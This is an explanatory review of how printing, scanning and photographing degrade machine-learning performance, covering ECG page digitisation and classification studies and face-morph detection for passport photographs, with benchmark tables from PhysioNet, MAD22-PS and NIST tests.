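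A scan also needs enough resolution to capture an ECG's content, most of which lies below 100 cycles per second. A sampled signal can represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the trace needs about 200 samples a second. One inch of paper holds 1.016 seconds at the usual speed, so a scan at D dots per inch samples the trace D / 1.016 times a second, or about 197 times at 200 dots per inch. Shivashankara and colleagues therefore recommend at least 200 dots per inch.

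Many classifiers then lose most of this detail by shrinking the image. If a letter-size page, 279 millimetres wide, is shrunk to the common input width of 224 pixels, each pixel covers 1.25 millimetres, or 0.05 seconds. The fine grid disappears, and the main spike of a normal heartbeat is about two pixels wide. In *Dual Deep Learning System to Digitize and Classify 12-lead ECGs*, Chou and González (2024) used 600 pixels because they thought 224 would remove relevant features.

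### Drawing pages from digital recordings

ECG-Image-Kit is a hand-built simulator that starts from a digital recording and draws the page a hospital might have printed. It can then damage the page in several steps:

1. The program plots the leads on a grid, in a chosen layout. The developers also added electrical noise to some recordings before plotting them, to imitate interference from muscles or the power supply.
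2. It prints lead names, dates and patient details, which may overlap the trace.
3. It picks medical terms from texts about heart disease, and a neural network renders them in one of seven styles of handwriting.
4. It draws creases as evenly spaced, blurred lines. For wrinkles, it takes patches from a picture of wrinkled paper and joins them along the path where neighbouring patches differ least.
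5. It rotates the page or changes its perspective.
6. It adds random noise and stray black or white pixels, and shifts the colours to imitate ageing paper.

The fifth step moves each point (x, y) to a new position:

```
x' = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + i)
y' = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + i)
```

When g and h are zero, parallel lines stay parallel, as in a scan of a flat sheet. Other values make the lines converge, as in a photograph taken from an angle. None of the published steps imitates halftoning or ink spread, so they simulate damage from paper and cameras more than from printers.

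A page drawn from a recording keeps the recording's diagnosis, so nobody has to examine a new patient or label a new image. For digitisation, the recording also provides the exact signal to be recovered from the page. The main source is PTB-XL, a public German collection of 21,799 ten-second recordings from 18,869 patients. Using public recordings also avoids the privacy problems of releasing hospital paperwork.

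Drawing more pages from the same recordings does not add patients, though. Antoni, Bruoth and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Signal and Image-based ECG Classification and Its Performance*, drew 20 pages from each of 123,738 recordings, for nearly 2.5 million images. Only 179 of those recordings had a firm label of acute myocardial infarction, a heart attack in progress, and their classifier did worst on that diagnosis. Simulated damage can also make a label wrong. Xie and colleagues, who used their own simulator, acknowledge that some of their degraded pages may have lost the features needed for the diagnosis, but they did not remove them.

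### Coffee, soy sauce and mould

Reyna and colleagues used ECG-Image-Kit to draw pages from 977 PTB-XL recordings and 1,000 from Emory Healthcare in the United States, then damaged prints of them. They printed the pages on letter-size paper with a laser printer at 600 dots per inch and scanned them in colour and greyscale on a Brother office machine. A code in the corner of each page let software match the scan to its recording. They also photographed the clean prints with four mobile phones under office lights.

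The researchers then soaked the prints in water and stained them with coffee and soy sauce. They left them under a ceiling fan for about 12 hours and ironed some that were still wet, which scorched a few. They photographed stained PTB-XL pages while most were still damp. Then they sealed the papers in envelopes for six weeks in a humid place, where many grew mould, and scanned and photographed them again. The fragile sheets often jammed the scanner, which creased many and destroyed two. Including photographs of the pages displayed on a computer monitor, the collection contained 35,595 images.

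These images contain real ink, scanner noise and damage, but from only one model of printer and one of scanner. ECG-Image-Kit also drew the pages, in its default layout. The design is therefore familiar to a system trained on ECG-Image-Kit's pages, and much of the difference between training and test comes from the printing, the damage and the camera or scanner.

### The 2024 contest

PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, used the collection as the hidden test set for its annual contest, the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge. *Digitization and Classification of ECG Images* (Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues, 2024) describes this edition, which drew 62 teams. For training, the organisers supplied PTB-XL recordings, labels and ECG pages drawn from the recordings, and teams could generate more pages. Teams could enter the digitisation task, the classification task or both.

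The digitisation score was the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB). For a true signal s and a recovered signal r,

```
SNR = 10 × log10( sum of s² / sum of (s − r)² )
```

At 10 dB, the error has a tenth of the signal's energy. A flat line at zero scores 0 dB, because the error then equals the signal. A program that draws a spike of the right shape entirely beside the true one scores even lower, at −3 dB, because the error contains both spikes. To limit this problem, the scoring software shifted each trace by up to half a second and 1 millivolt to find the best match, but a shift can't correct the stretching or bending caused by curved paper.

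The classification task had eleven categories, including a normal ECG, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and old and acute heart attacks. For each category, the F-measure combines the share of a program's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The final score was the average F-measure across categories, so a rare diagnosis counted as much as a common one.

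Krones and colleagues won the digitisation task with 12.15 dB, ahead of BAPORLab with 5.49 dB. The winning model had reached 17.02 dB on synthetic pages made from recordings held out of training, so its error on real scans had about three times as much energy relative to the signal as on those pages. Adding more kinds of distortion to the training pages did not clearly help. A second model, trained on more than twice as many pages with handwriting, corner codes and extra colours, scored only 9.42 dB on the scans. But the team had also changed how it marked the trace's pixels in the training labels, so the added distortions may not have caused the lower score.

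The winning score is hard to compare with the contest's results on other kinds of image. PhysioNet's *Results for the 2024 Challenge* gives the winning team 12.15 dB for colour and black-and-white scans of PTB-XL pages together, but PhysioNet's separate figures for the team's clean scans are 4.93 dB in colour and 3.48 dB in black and white. These average 4.20 dB, the contest score of a third model from the same team. The separate figures, including the negative ones for photographs, are therefore probably for that weaker model. BAPORLab's separate figures for clean scans are higher, at 6.22 dB in colour and 4.74 dB in black and white.

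A more serious problem with the classification scores is that the models had apparently trained on the recordings used to test them. The public training set contained 21,799 recordings from PTB-XL, as many as the whole collection holds, and the hidden PTB-XL pages came from the same collection. Teams had not seen the scans, but their models had apparently trained on drawings of the same heartbeats with the same diagnoses. *Image-Based Electrocardiogram Classification Using Pre-trained ConvNext* (Dias, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning classifier, which scored 0.817 on the hidden scans but only 0.698 on drawn pages from recordings it had not trained on. Overlap between the training and test recordings is a simpler explanation for this gap than the one Dias and colleagues suggest, which is that the hidden set happened to suit their model. The classifier would probably score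 lower than 0.817 on new patients.

### Scans, photographs and damaged sheets

The overlap matters less when comparing conditions, because all the images in these tests came from PTB-XL recordings. In the table, AIMED is the team of Dias and colleagues, and Inventec is the team of Chou and González, which came second in classification.

| Hidden images | AIMED, F-measure | Inventec, F-measure | BAPORLab, SNR (dB) |
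|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page, colour scan | 0.833 | 0.779 | 6.22 |
| Clean page, black-and-white scan | 0.796 | 0.628 | 4.74 |
| Deteriorated page, colour scan | 0.830 | 0.777 | 0.91 |
| Deteriorated page, black-and-white scan | 0.775 | 0.582 | 0.36 |
| Clean page, phone photograph | 0.644 | 0.697 | −0.26 |
| Stained page, phone photograph | 0.636 | 0.694 | −1.12 |
| Deteriorated page, phone photograph | 0.711 | 0.739 | 0.81 |
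| Computer monitor, phone photograph | 0.636 | 0.726 | 0.12 |

Stains, creases and mould hardly affected classification from colour scans but almost ruined digitisation. A small bend in the paper shifts every later spike away from its true time, which greatly lowers the signal-to-noise ratio but leaves the heartbeat's shape recognisable.

Removing colour lowered Inventec's score far more than mould did. On a colour page, the black trace stands out from the red grid, but in greyscale both are shades of grey. On clean pages, removing colour lowered AIMED's score by only 4 points, compared with 15 for Inventec. This may be because AIMED converted its training pages to greyscale, so its model never learned to use colour. AIMED trained on more than 100,000 real ECG images from a Brazilian hospital, which may also have helped.

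Photographs show the opposite pattern, with AIMED scoring 19 points lower than on clean pages and Inventec 8 points lower. Preprocessing may explain the difference. Inventec's software finds the grid, crops away everything else and straightens the page, whereas AIMED describes only resizing and conversion to grey. *A Deep Learning Pipeline Using Synthetic Data to Improve Interpretation* (Wang, Nadarajah and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It tested a classifier on simulated photographs of ECGs lying on tables and measured AUROC, the chance that a page with a given diagnosis gets a higher score than a page without it. Cropping to the page raised the AUROC from 0.753 to 0.868. A more elaborate method that also corrected the perspective reached only 0.834, so extra processing can make results worse.

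Both teams did better on photographs of deteriorated pages than on photographs of clean ones. This may be because the researchers used different phones for the two sets, since the damage itself is unlikely to have helped.

### Reading the picture or recovering the signal

Reyna and colleagues found that some teams with negative SNRs came close to the best classification scores. Inventec's results may show why. Its digitiser scored −2.16 dB on colour scans of deteriorated pages, worse than a flat line, but its classifier was a separate network that didn't use the digitised signal, and it scored 0.777 on the same kind of page. A poor SNR can also make a digitised trace seem less medically useful than it is. Much of an ECG's energy is in its tall spikes, so misaligning them slightly lowers the SNR a lot, even if a doctor would read the trace in the same way.

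Antoni and colleagues compared an image classifier with a signal classifier on the same recordings and diagnoses. The image classifier had an average F-measure of 0.850 and the signal classifier 0.852, although the images were only 600 pixels wide and often showed just part of a lead. The difference is smaller than the variation between test rounds. Even perfect digitisation would therefore have improved the results by almost nothing, and real digitisation adds errors. However, the images were drawings, and the experiment did not test how much performance either approach would lose on scans.

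The signal can be more useful when the task depends on finer detail. Xie and colleagues trained models to predict a patient's sex from an ECG, using a tenth of the available labels. The best signal model reached an AUROC of 0.866, and the best image model reached 0.822 on clean pages. For structural heart disease (faults in the heart's valves, walls or chambers), the figures were almost equal, at 0.795 and 0.793. The signal models received the original digital recordings, so the comparison leaves out digitisation errors.

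Classifying the image directly needs more computing than classifying the signal. The image network of Antoni and colleagues had 27.8 million parameters and took 46 hours to train, compared with 1.2 million and under 3 hours for the signal network. A recovered signal also works with existing ECG software, and a doctor can lay it over the scan to check it. Stenhede's digitiser leaves gaps where it can't read the trace, which is safer than filling them with a plausible but false heartbeat. But a digitiser can also recover a trace correctly and assign it to the wrong lead, as Inventec's sometimes did, and a program that reads only the signal can't detect the error.

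### The printer, the page design and the hospital

A system may fail at a new hospital because of the hospital's scanner, its page design, its patients or the way its doctors label disease. Antoni and colleagues' F-measure fell from 0.850 on drawn pages to 0.645 on the contest's scans. They blame this mainly on differences in what the diagnostic labels meant, because they had combined six collections with different codes and left uncertain cases out of their own scoring. Black-and-white scans also contributed. The drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of printing.

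Page design can lower a digitiser's score even without any printing. On drawn pages, the Inventec digitiser scored 2.29 dB when the pages were unmodified, 1.49 dB with rotation and perspective changes, and 0.66 dB when the number of long strips at the bottom varied. Chou and González found that it often missed some of these strips. It scored higher on clean colour scans, at 4.10 dB, so a familiar layout apparently affected its score more than ink and paper did.

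Stenhede and colleagues developed their digitiser entirely on simulated pages, then tested it on ECGs from 266 patients at Akershus in Norway. Each ECG filled two sheets of thermal paper, which the researchers scanned and also photographed with two phones. The average SNR was 19.65 dB for the scans and 12.19 and 10.47 dB for the two sets of phone photos. Since the sheets were the same, the loss of 7 to 9 dB came from photographing them instead of scanning them.

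On the clean colour scans in ECG-Image-Database, the same digitiser reached only 7.34 dB. This was better than any contest team's score for that condition, although the contest figures cover only PTB-XL pages and the later test may have included Emory's. It was still 12 dB below the result at Akershus, so the digitiser did much better on real paper ECGs from an unfamiliar hospital than on laboratory prints. Stenhede and colleagues point to the faster paper speed at Akershus, which spreads each heartbeat over twice the width. The laboratory pages may also have lost detail before printing, because ECG-Image-Kit drew them at 200 pixels per inch.

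There is less evidence that simulated pages help a classifier with real ones. Wang and colleagues won a 2024 contest run by the British Heart Foundation, but its test pages were also simulated. Preliminary training on other collections of real ECG images raised their AUROC from 0.817 to 0.873. Adding simulated pages to that stage gave 0.868. After further tuning, the version with simulated pages from a Brazilian collection reached 0.943. Their best published score, 0.968, apparently came from a version with pages drawn from PTB-XL, as the test pages were. Unless they left the test recordings out of training, this score has the same weakness as the 2024 PhysioNet results.

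Xie and colleagues tested their method, RobECG-CL, on real scans as well as simulated pages. It first trains a network without diagnoses. It draws a clean page and several increasingly damaged copies, then teaches the network to give them all similar internal descriptions, with mildly damaged copies closer to the clean page than badly damaged ones. On simulated pages, this made the network much more stable. With a tenth of the labels for structural heart disease, its AUROC fell from 0.738 on clean pages to 0.715 at the worst of four damage levels, while that of MoCo, a standard method of the same general kind, fell from 0.768 to 0.644. Part of RobECG-CL's advantage may come from training on the damage used in the test, since MoCo's training did not pair clean pages with these damaged copies.

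The advantage nearly disappeared on 312 scanned ECGs from a hospital in Nanjing. Over the 12 most common diagnoses, RobECG-CL averaged an AUROC of 0.765 and MoCo 0.767. RobECG-CL came first over all 37 diagnoses, but the other 25 had at most 20 cases each. PULSE, a larger model, had beaten both at detecting structural heart disease on clean simulated pages, but it scored 0.722 here. Its developers drew its training pages with ECG-Image-Kit (*Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, 2024). The Nanjing scans may have had little of the severe damage that RobECG-CL was built to handle. All the methods also trained on four fifths of these scans and were tested on the rest, so none relied on simulated pages alone.

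ECG-Image-Database could separate these causes better than the published tests have, because it contains both the original page files and their scans, from two hospitals. If researchers trained a classifier without the 977 test recordings from PTB-XL, the difference between its scores on a file and on a scan of the same page would measure the loss from printing and scanning. The difference between its scores on PTB-XL files and on Emory files would measure the effect of a new hospital, if the labels meant the same thing in both.

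## Detecting blended faces in passport photographs

Morph detectors classify portraits as genuine photographs or morphs, which blend two faces. Much of the evidence of blending is fine detail, which printing and scanning tend to remove. This makes the task harder than classifying paper ECGs, where the shape of a heartbeat is large enough to survive most printers and scanners.

The fraud usually requires two people who look somewhat alike. As Ferrara and colleagues describe it, one applies for a passport with a morph of both faces, and the officer accepts the picture because it resembles the applicant. The other can then travel on the same passport, which is a real document and passes any test for forgery. Nobody knows how often this happens. The known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration checks, according to Ngan and Grother (2025) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation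 (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### How software blends two faces

The older method starts by marking the same points on both portraits, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Software stretches each face until the points coincide, then mixes the two pixel by pixel. For portraits A and B, the morph M at position p is

```
M(p) = (1 − α) × A( w_A(p) ) + α × B( w_B(p) )
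```

where w_A(p) and w_B(p) are the matching positions in the originals and α is B's share of the mixture. If a point on the cheek has a value of 180 in A and 140 in B, a morph with α = 0.3 gives it 0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 140 = 168. A small α makes the picture look more like A, who has to convince the passport officer, but lowers the chance that a border gate will accept B.

Newer programs mix internal descriptions of the two faces instead of their pixels, and a neural network generates a new face from the mixture. *MIPGAN* (2020) presents one such program, and MorDIFF is another. Their morphs lack the double edges that appear where two outlines don't line up, and are technically similar to wholly generated faces.

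### Why blending leaves traces, and why printing hides them

Carelessly made morphs have visible faults. Ngan and Grother suggest checking the iris, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and looking for uneven skin texture. A forger can retouch these faults, so detectors also use traces that people can't see.

One such trace is noise. Every digital photograph contains some random noise from the camera's sensor, and blending two photographs averages it. If the noise in each has standard deviation s and the two are independent, then

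```
noise in the morph = s × √( (1 − α)² + α² )
```

For an equal mixture, this comes to 0.71 × s, so the morph has 29 percent less noise than either original. The stretching smooths the image a little more, because the software interpolates between pixels. Some detectors measure noise directly. Others analyse frequencies, or compare each pixel with its neighbours and count how often each pattern of lighter and darker neighbours occurs.

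Suppose the noise is 4 grey levels in a genuine portrait and 2.8 in a morph. The repeated prints that Tkachenko and colleagues scanned imply that one trip through a printer and scanner adds noise of about 14.7 / √2 = 10.4 levels. Independent noise adds up by squares, so the scans have

```
genuine:  √( 4² + 10.4² )   ≈ 11.1
morph:    √( 2.8² + 10.4² ) ≈ 10.8
```

The difference has shrunk from 29 percent to about 3 percent. A portrait would probably pick up less noise than the harsh black-and-white texture did, but this calculation leaves out the fact that printing blurs away part of the camera's noise.

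### Why passport offices scan photographs

A few countries offer online portals for passport photographs. In most countries, according to *Simulating Print/Scan Textures for Morphing Attack Detection* by Tapia, Busch and colleagues, the applicant supplies a print, and the office scans it for the passport's data page and chip. Applications by post depend on this. Investigators who have only the print also lack the original file's metadata, which can include the date, the camera and occasionally the name of the morphing program.

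The chip has little storage, so the passport office must compress the scan heavily. The tests in *MIPGAN* imitate this by reducing each scan to 15 kilobytes. An uncompressed colour scan of a 70 × 100 mm photograph at 300 dots per inch takes about 2.9 million bytes, nearly 200 times as much. A detector at the border reads the compressed image from the chip, so it has less detail to examine than one at the passport office.

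### Eight detectors before and after printing

To measure the loss, Paulo and colleagues printed and scanned every image in a public collection of digital portraits and morphs. The printed version, MAD22-PS, contains 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs from six morphing programs. They printed the pictures at 70 × 100 mm on glossy paper, four to a sheet, with a Xerox laser printer. Then they scanned the sheets on two Konica Minolta office machines, each at 300 and 600 dots per inch. Software straightened the scans and cropped them the same way as the digital files, without sharpening or cleaning them.

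The eight detectors were trained only on digital images. The table gives each detector's equal error rate (EER), in percent, on images from the first scanner, averaged over the six morphing programs.

| Detector | What it uses | Digital | 600 dpi | 300 dpi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | Large pretrained model, simulated morphing faults | 1.06 | 7.27 | 8.41 |
| Inception-MAD | Convolutional network | 9.66 | 31.25 | 33.99 |
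| OrthoMAD | ResNet-18 that separates two identities | 8.70 | 32.78 | 30.38 |
| MADation (ViT-L) | Large pretrained model | 11.95 | 35.59 | 34.45 |
| MixFaceNet-MAD | Small convolutional network | 12.83 | 36.83 | 31.21 |
| MADation (ViT-B) | Smaller version of the same model | 11.89 | 53.56 | 56.16 |
| PCA-MAD | Simple texture statistics | 26.82 | 60.03 | 63.60 |
| FD-MAD | Frequency patterns | 5.10 | 77.51 | 75.58 |
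| Average | | 11.00 | 41.85 | 41.72 |

FD-MAD was second best on the digital files and worst on the scans. SelfMAD++ was best on both, which is hard to reconcile with an earlier NIST description of printed and scanned morphs as retaining virtually no traces of manipulation. Its developers trained it to recognise many kinds of simulated blending faults rather than the faults typical of particular morphing programs. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this made it more robust, though it is the only detector of its kind in the test. Its large pretrained model can't fully explain its results, because both versions of MADation also have one and did much worse.

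Even SelfMAD++ is not accurate enough to run unattended. Its average EER of 7.27 percent across six morphing programs means that it wrongly flags about one genuine photograph in 14. Its EER was 26.47 percent for morphs from a program called WebMorph and averaged about 3.4 percent for the other five.

With 204 genuine photographs, each one wrongly flagged adds 0.49 percentage points to the error rate. The 26.47 percent for WebMorph corresponds to 54 photographs, and one result of 0.49 percent to a single photograph. For an EER near 7 percent, chance can account for about 3.5 points in either direction. The test therefore can't show whether SelfMAD++ does better at 600 dots per inch than at 300, but the losses of the other seven detectors are far too large to be due to chance.

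The average EER was again about 39 to 40 percent when the second scanner read the same sheets, so the loss is not specific to one scanner. But every sheet came from one laser printer, which limits the result more than the number of photographs does. A laser printer builds a face from dots of toner. Photographers and photo booths often use other processes with smoother tones, which might preserve more of the evidence. However, many countries ask for a photograph about half as tall as these prints, and a smaller face covers fewer printer dots, so it would lose more of the evidence.

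### When morphs look more genuine than genuine photographs

FD-MAD reversed the rankings most severely, but milder reversals were common. Of the 48 combinations of detector and morphing program, 15 had an EER above 50 percent at 600 dots per inch. For MorDIFF, five of the eight detectors ranked morphs as more genuine than real photographs.

Where the ranking reversed completely, the scans still contain information that distinguishes morphs from genuine photographs, and a detector trained on scans could presumably learn to use it correctly. The cause of the reversals is uncertain. Perhaps FD-MAD learned to recognise a fine pattern that face generators leave in digital files. If printing erases that pattern and adds texture, the score may depend mostly on how much texture a scan has, and genuine photographs may have more. Alternatively, if the genuine photographs and the morphs were on separate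 sheets, toner drift in the printer or automatic contrast in the scanner could have made the two groups differ. Page content caused a similar problem in the ballot tests.

Printing impaired the detection of generated morphs much more than that of pixel-blended ones. For the three programs that blend pixels, the average EER rose from 8.4 to 28.5 percent. For the three that generate a new face, it rose from 13.6 to 55.2 percent. How hard a morph was to detect as a digital file also did not reliably predict how hard it was to detect on paper. Detectors had an average EER of only 0.70 percent on digital morphs from FaceMorpher, one of the pixel-blending programs, but 25.90 percent on scans.

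### Why a finer scan did not help

Doubling the scan resolution from 300 to 600 dots per inch changed the average EER by only 0.13 points, and four of the eight detectors did slightly better at 300. A 70 × 100 mm print produces a scan of about 827 × 1,181 pixels at 300 dots per inch and 1,654 × 2,362 at 600. The larger scan has four times as many pixels, but it can't recover detail lost in printing, and much of the detail it adds is in the toner dots. The detectors then usually shrink the image to a fixed size, which discards most of the extra pixels.

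Resolution matters when the extra pixels carry information about the face. For an earlier NIST test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) made digital morphs at a very high resolution and shrank them in steps. Some detectors made fewer errors as the images got larger, up to about 600 pixels between the eyes. At a fixed threshold, though, the larger versions produced fewer false alarms but more missed morphs. An office that changes its scanner settings should therefore recheck its threshold, even if the EER stays the same.

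### Why face recognition still accepts the morphs

A morph is useful to a criminal only if the software at a border gate matches it to both people whose faces were blended. Paulo and colleagues ran four face-recognition systems at a threshold that should accept only one in a thousand pairs of unrelated faces. Depending on the system and the morphing program, the systems accepted between 71 and 99 percent of comparisons between a digital morph and its contributors. After printing and scanning, the range was 81 to nearly 100 percent. The ArcFace system's acceptance rate for morphs made with the MIPGAN-II program rose from 70.8 to 89.2 percent at 600 dots per inch.

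Face recognition probably relies on coarse facial structure, which survives printing, but that alone can't explain an increase. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing smooths away unnatural details that had made the morph a poorer match. But the thresholds came from unprinted photographs, so if printing raises similarity scores for all pairs of faces, the systems would also accept more strangers, and the increase would have little to do with morphs.

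*The Impact of Print-Scanning in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios* (Neddo, Blasingame and Liu, 2024) found the same combination with three other face-recognition systems and a different printer. Across several conditions, printing increased the acceptance of morphs by up to 8.48 percent and increased the rate at which a detector not trained on scans missed them by up to 96.12 percent.

### The NIST tests, where genuine photographs set off alarms

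The NIST test shows whether a detector in service would miss morphs or flag honest applicants, which an EER can't show, because each developer fixed their detector's decision threshold in advance. Ngan and colleagues printed and scanned 61 morphs and 64 genuine photographs, using a HiTi photo printer and a Fujitsu scanner at 300 dots per inch. Nine detectors from three European universities classified the scans.

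The next table compares these results with those for digital files. The same program, written at the University of Bologna, made the digital morphs from the same number of source photographs. Each figure is a share of the photographs or morphs.

| Detector | Genuine flagged, digital | Genuine flagged, scanned | Morphs missed, digital | Morphs missed, scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ntnussl-002 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
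| hdaprnu-004 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| hdalbp-006 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| hdalbp-005 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| hdalaplace-001 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| hdaprnu-002 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| hdabsif-004 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ntnussl-001 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| unibo-000 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Seven of the nine detectors flagged between 54 and 100 percent of the genuine scans, far too many for a passport office to handle. Printing explains only part of this, because three of the seven had already flagged at least 78 percent of the digital originals, and one of those three did better on the scans. The clearest effect was on ntnussl-002, which classified every digital image as genuine but classified every scanned morph, and three quarters of the genuine scans, as morphs. NIST told the software which images were scans, so a detector may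 also have switched to different settings for them.

Bologna's own detector, unibo-000, erred in the opposite direction. It had caught all the digital morphs, but it missed 49 percent of the scanned ones and flagged far fewer genuine photographs. The direction of error therefore depends on the detector, so an office can't assume that scans will make a detector flag too many genuine photographs rather than miss morphs.

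When Ngan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 10 percent of the genuine scans, the best detector missed 18 percent of the morphs, unibo-000 missed 33 percent, and the rest missed 51 to 100 percent. These figures are rough because 10 percent of the 64 genuine scans is only about six.

NIST has continued the test under the name *FATE MORPH*, and its page lists an edition of 9 January 2026 that added a detector from the company secunet. The main accuracy table now gives the share of morphs missed when a detector flags only 0.3 percent of genuine photographs. MAD22-PS is too small to measure this, since 0.3 percent of its 204 genuine photographs is less than one.

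The NIST collection of printed photographs has also grown, to 3,604 morphs and 2,739 source photographs, according to Neurotechnology's *FATE MORPH* commentary, which is based on the results of December 2023. The company's own detector missed 12.3 percent of the scanned morphs at a 10 percent false alarm rate and 76.3 percent at a 1 percent rate. The commentary lists 1.2 and 16.9 percent for the best competitor, but those figures may belong to a detector that also received a live photograph of the traveller. For another group of morphs, the commentary lists the best competitor at 35.7 percent, exactly the score of such a two-image detector in *FRVT MORPH*, a NIST presentation by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022).

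### Training with a formula for print-scan

Ferrara and colleagues trained detectors on images from their hand-built simulator instead of real scans. They started with 560 genuine photographs and 560 morphs of 280 people and made an imitation scan of each, applying the same tone curve and the same mild 3 × 3 pixel blur to every image. They then enlarged the set by mirroring the images, rotating them by five degrees, shifting them by a pixel and cropping them in different places. They used the enlarged set to train four existing networks, two previously trained on everyday photographs and two on faces.

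Ferrara and colleagues report a significant improvement on real scans. How far this would carry over to a passport office depends on what in each test was new to the classifier. One test used 130 genuine photographs and 100 morphs that a professional photographer had printed on photographic paper. The training used no real scans, but the researchers had chosen the simulator's settings to resemble these prints, so the printer and scanner were not entirely new. The morphing method was not new either, although the test morphs had been retouched by hand.

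They also submitted their detectors to NIST and to SOTAMD, a European test whose organisers keep the images secret. The small NIST set of printed morphs came from Bologna's own program, so it tested the detectors on a new printer and scanner but not on a new kind of morph. SOTAMD is more demanding because it combines several morphing methods with several printers and scanners.

The simulator's single setting is a weakness, because a network trained on one blur and one tone curve may learn those particular distortions instead of learning to ignore them. Drawing new settings at random for each image would take almost no extra work.

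### Learning print-scan from examples

Tapia and colleagues used a learned simulator based on pix2pix, a general method for turning one kind of image into another. It needs real pairs. Write x for a digital portrait, y for the scan of its print and G for the network that produces imitation scans. A second network, D, receives a portrait together with either the real scan or the imitation and estimates the probability that the scan is real. Training looks for

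```
minimise over G, maximise over D:
    average of  [ log D(x, y) + log( 1 − D(x, G(x)) ) ]
  + λ × average of  | y − G(x) |
```

The first average is high when D distinguishes real scans from imitations, so training adjusts D to raise it and G to lower it. The second average measures how far the imitation is from the real scan, pixel by pixel, and λ sets its weight.

Neither average would be enough alone. Suppose a certain grey scans as 100 in 60 percent of cases and as 180 in the other 40 percent, depending on where the printer's dots fall. If G can't predict where they fall, it minimises the second average by always outputting 100. This produces a flat patch without dots, which D would easily identify as fake. With only the first average, G might produce a convincing scan with the wrong colours or a slightly different face.

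The pixel comparison also requires precisely aligned pairs. CycleGAN avoids this problem because it does not need pairs. It trains on one pile of digital portraits and another of scans, which may show different people. One network, G, turns files into scans, and another, F, turns scans into files:

```
loss = penalty if G(x) does not look like a scan
     + penalty if F(y) does not look like a digital file
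     + λ × average of  [ | F(G(x)) − x | + | G(F(y)) − y | ]
```

Separate networks classify the results as real or generated, as in pix2pix. The last line penalises differences between the original image and the one recovered after a round trip. Without this penalty, G could turn every portrait into the same realistic scan of somebody else.

The round-trip requirement is questionable for morph detection. Real printing permanently destroys fine detail, but F can recover the original portrait only if G preserves that detail somewhere in the imitation scan. G may therefore retain faint traces of blending that a real printer would erase, and a detector could learn to depend on them. The label "morph" can also become wrong if the digital pile is mostly morphs and the scanned pile mostly genuine photographs, because G can then make its output more convincing by removing the signs of blending.

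### What the learned simulator added

Tapia and colleagues used photographs of 533 people. They printed 984 genuine photographs and 964 morphs from each of four programs on glossy paper, and scanned the prints at 600 dots per inch. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on counts of local light-and-dark patterns. They used morphs from one program for training and morphs from the other three for testing. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) in percent.

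| Test morphs | Real scans | Simulated scans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceFusion | 13.49 | 24.86 | 5.64 |
| FaceMorpher | 13.09 | 17.96 | 5.91 |
| OpenCV | 11.51 | 20.38 | 4.46 |
| Average | 12.69 | 21.06 | 5.33 |

Adding simulated scans to the real ones cut the average error by more than half, while simulated scans alone gave the worst results. If all the test images were real scans, this is good evidence that simulated scans help when added to real ones, but it doesn't support using them as a replacement. However, Tapia and colleagues describe each column as a test "applied to" that set of images, so it is unclear whether the test images also included simulated scans. If they did, part of the improvement may only show that simulated scans are easier to classify after a detector has trained on similar ones.

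The test used new morphing programs and people who were new at least to the classifier, but the printing equipment was the same as in training. Tapia and colleagues describe no second set of devices, and pix2pix had learned from the same collection of scans. The experiment therefore can't show whether the simulator would help with another office's scanner. It also lacks a comparison with simpler augmentation, such as Ferrara's formula or plain blur, which might have produced some of the same gain. MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, reached 3.17 percent with real and simulated scans together, but there is no result for real scans alone, so the simulator's contribution is unknown.

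The simulated scans also did not match real scans closely. Tapia and colleagues measured the distance between groups of images using the features of a standard network, where zero means that the groups match. Simulated scans of genuine photographs were about 17 units from the real scans. Real scans of the best morphs were about 19 units from real scans of genuine photographs. By this crude measure, the simulator's error was nearly as large as the difference a detector has to find.

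### Newer work, and the shortage of printers

ID Tech Wire reported that a 2025 follow-up by Tapia and colleagues added CycleGAN to pix2pix, along with a second way of generating scans. Paulo and colleagues list the two studies as one entry in their summary of earlier work, with the same number of morphs and a single scanner. The follow-up therefore seems to add ways of imitating a scan but no new equipment to test them on.

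The same list shows that this field has used few printers and scanners. Of eight collections of printed morphs, including MAD22-PS, only SOTAMD combines several printers with several scanners. A 2026 study of a detector that matches images with text used two printers but only one scanner. Researchers have put more effort into varying the morphing programs, which is understandable because detectors do badly on morphs from unfamiliar programs. Biometric Update's 2026 report *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* says that unfamiliar programs remained a problem for detectors that examine only one image, even on digital files.

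*PW-MAD* (Damer, Spiller and colleagues, 2021) changed the training labels instead of the images. It trained a network to classify the whole picture and each of its pixels as morph or genuine, which makes it harder for the network to rely on one telltale spot that a printer might erase. The network was more accurate than several established detectors on a collection that included printed and scanned morphs. The approach could be combined with simulated scans.

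SelfMAD++ would be an obvious candidate for such a combination. Its training already generates images with artificial blending faults, and a developer could pass these through a print-scan simulator before feeding them to the network. Paulo and colleagues propose this and offer MAD22-PS as the test. They ask developers not to train on it or use it to choose a threshold, so that the test stays fair. A positive result would show that the method works with a new printer and scanner, as long as the simulator had not learned from the same printer and scanner models.

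### Comparing the photograph with a live face

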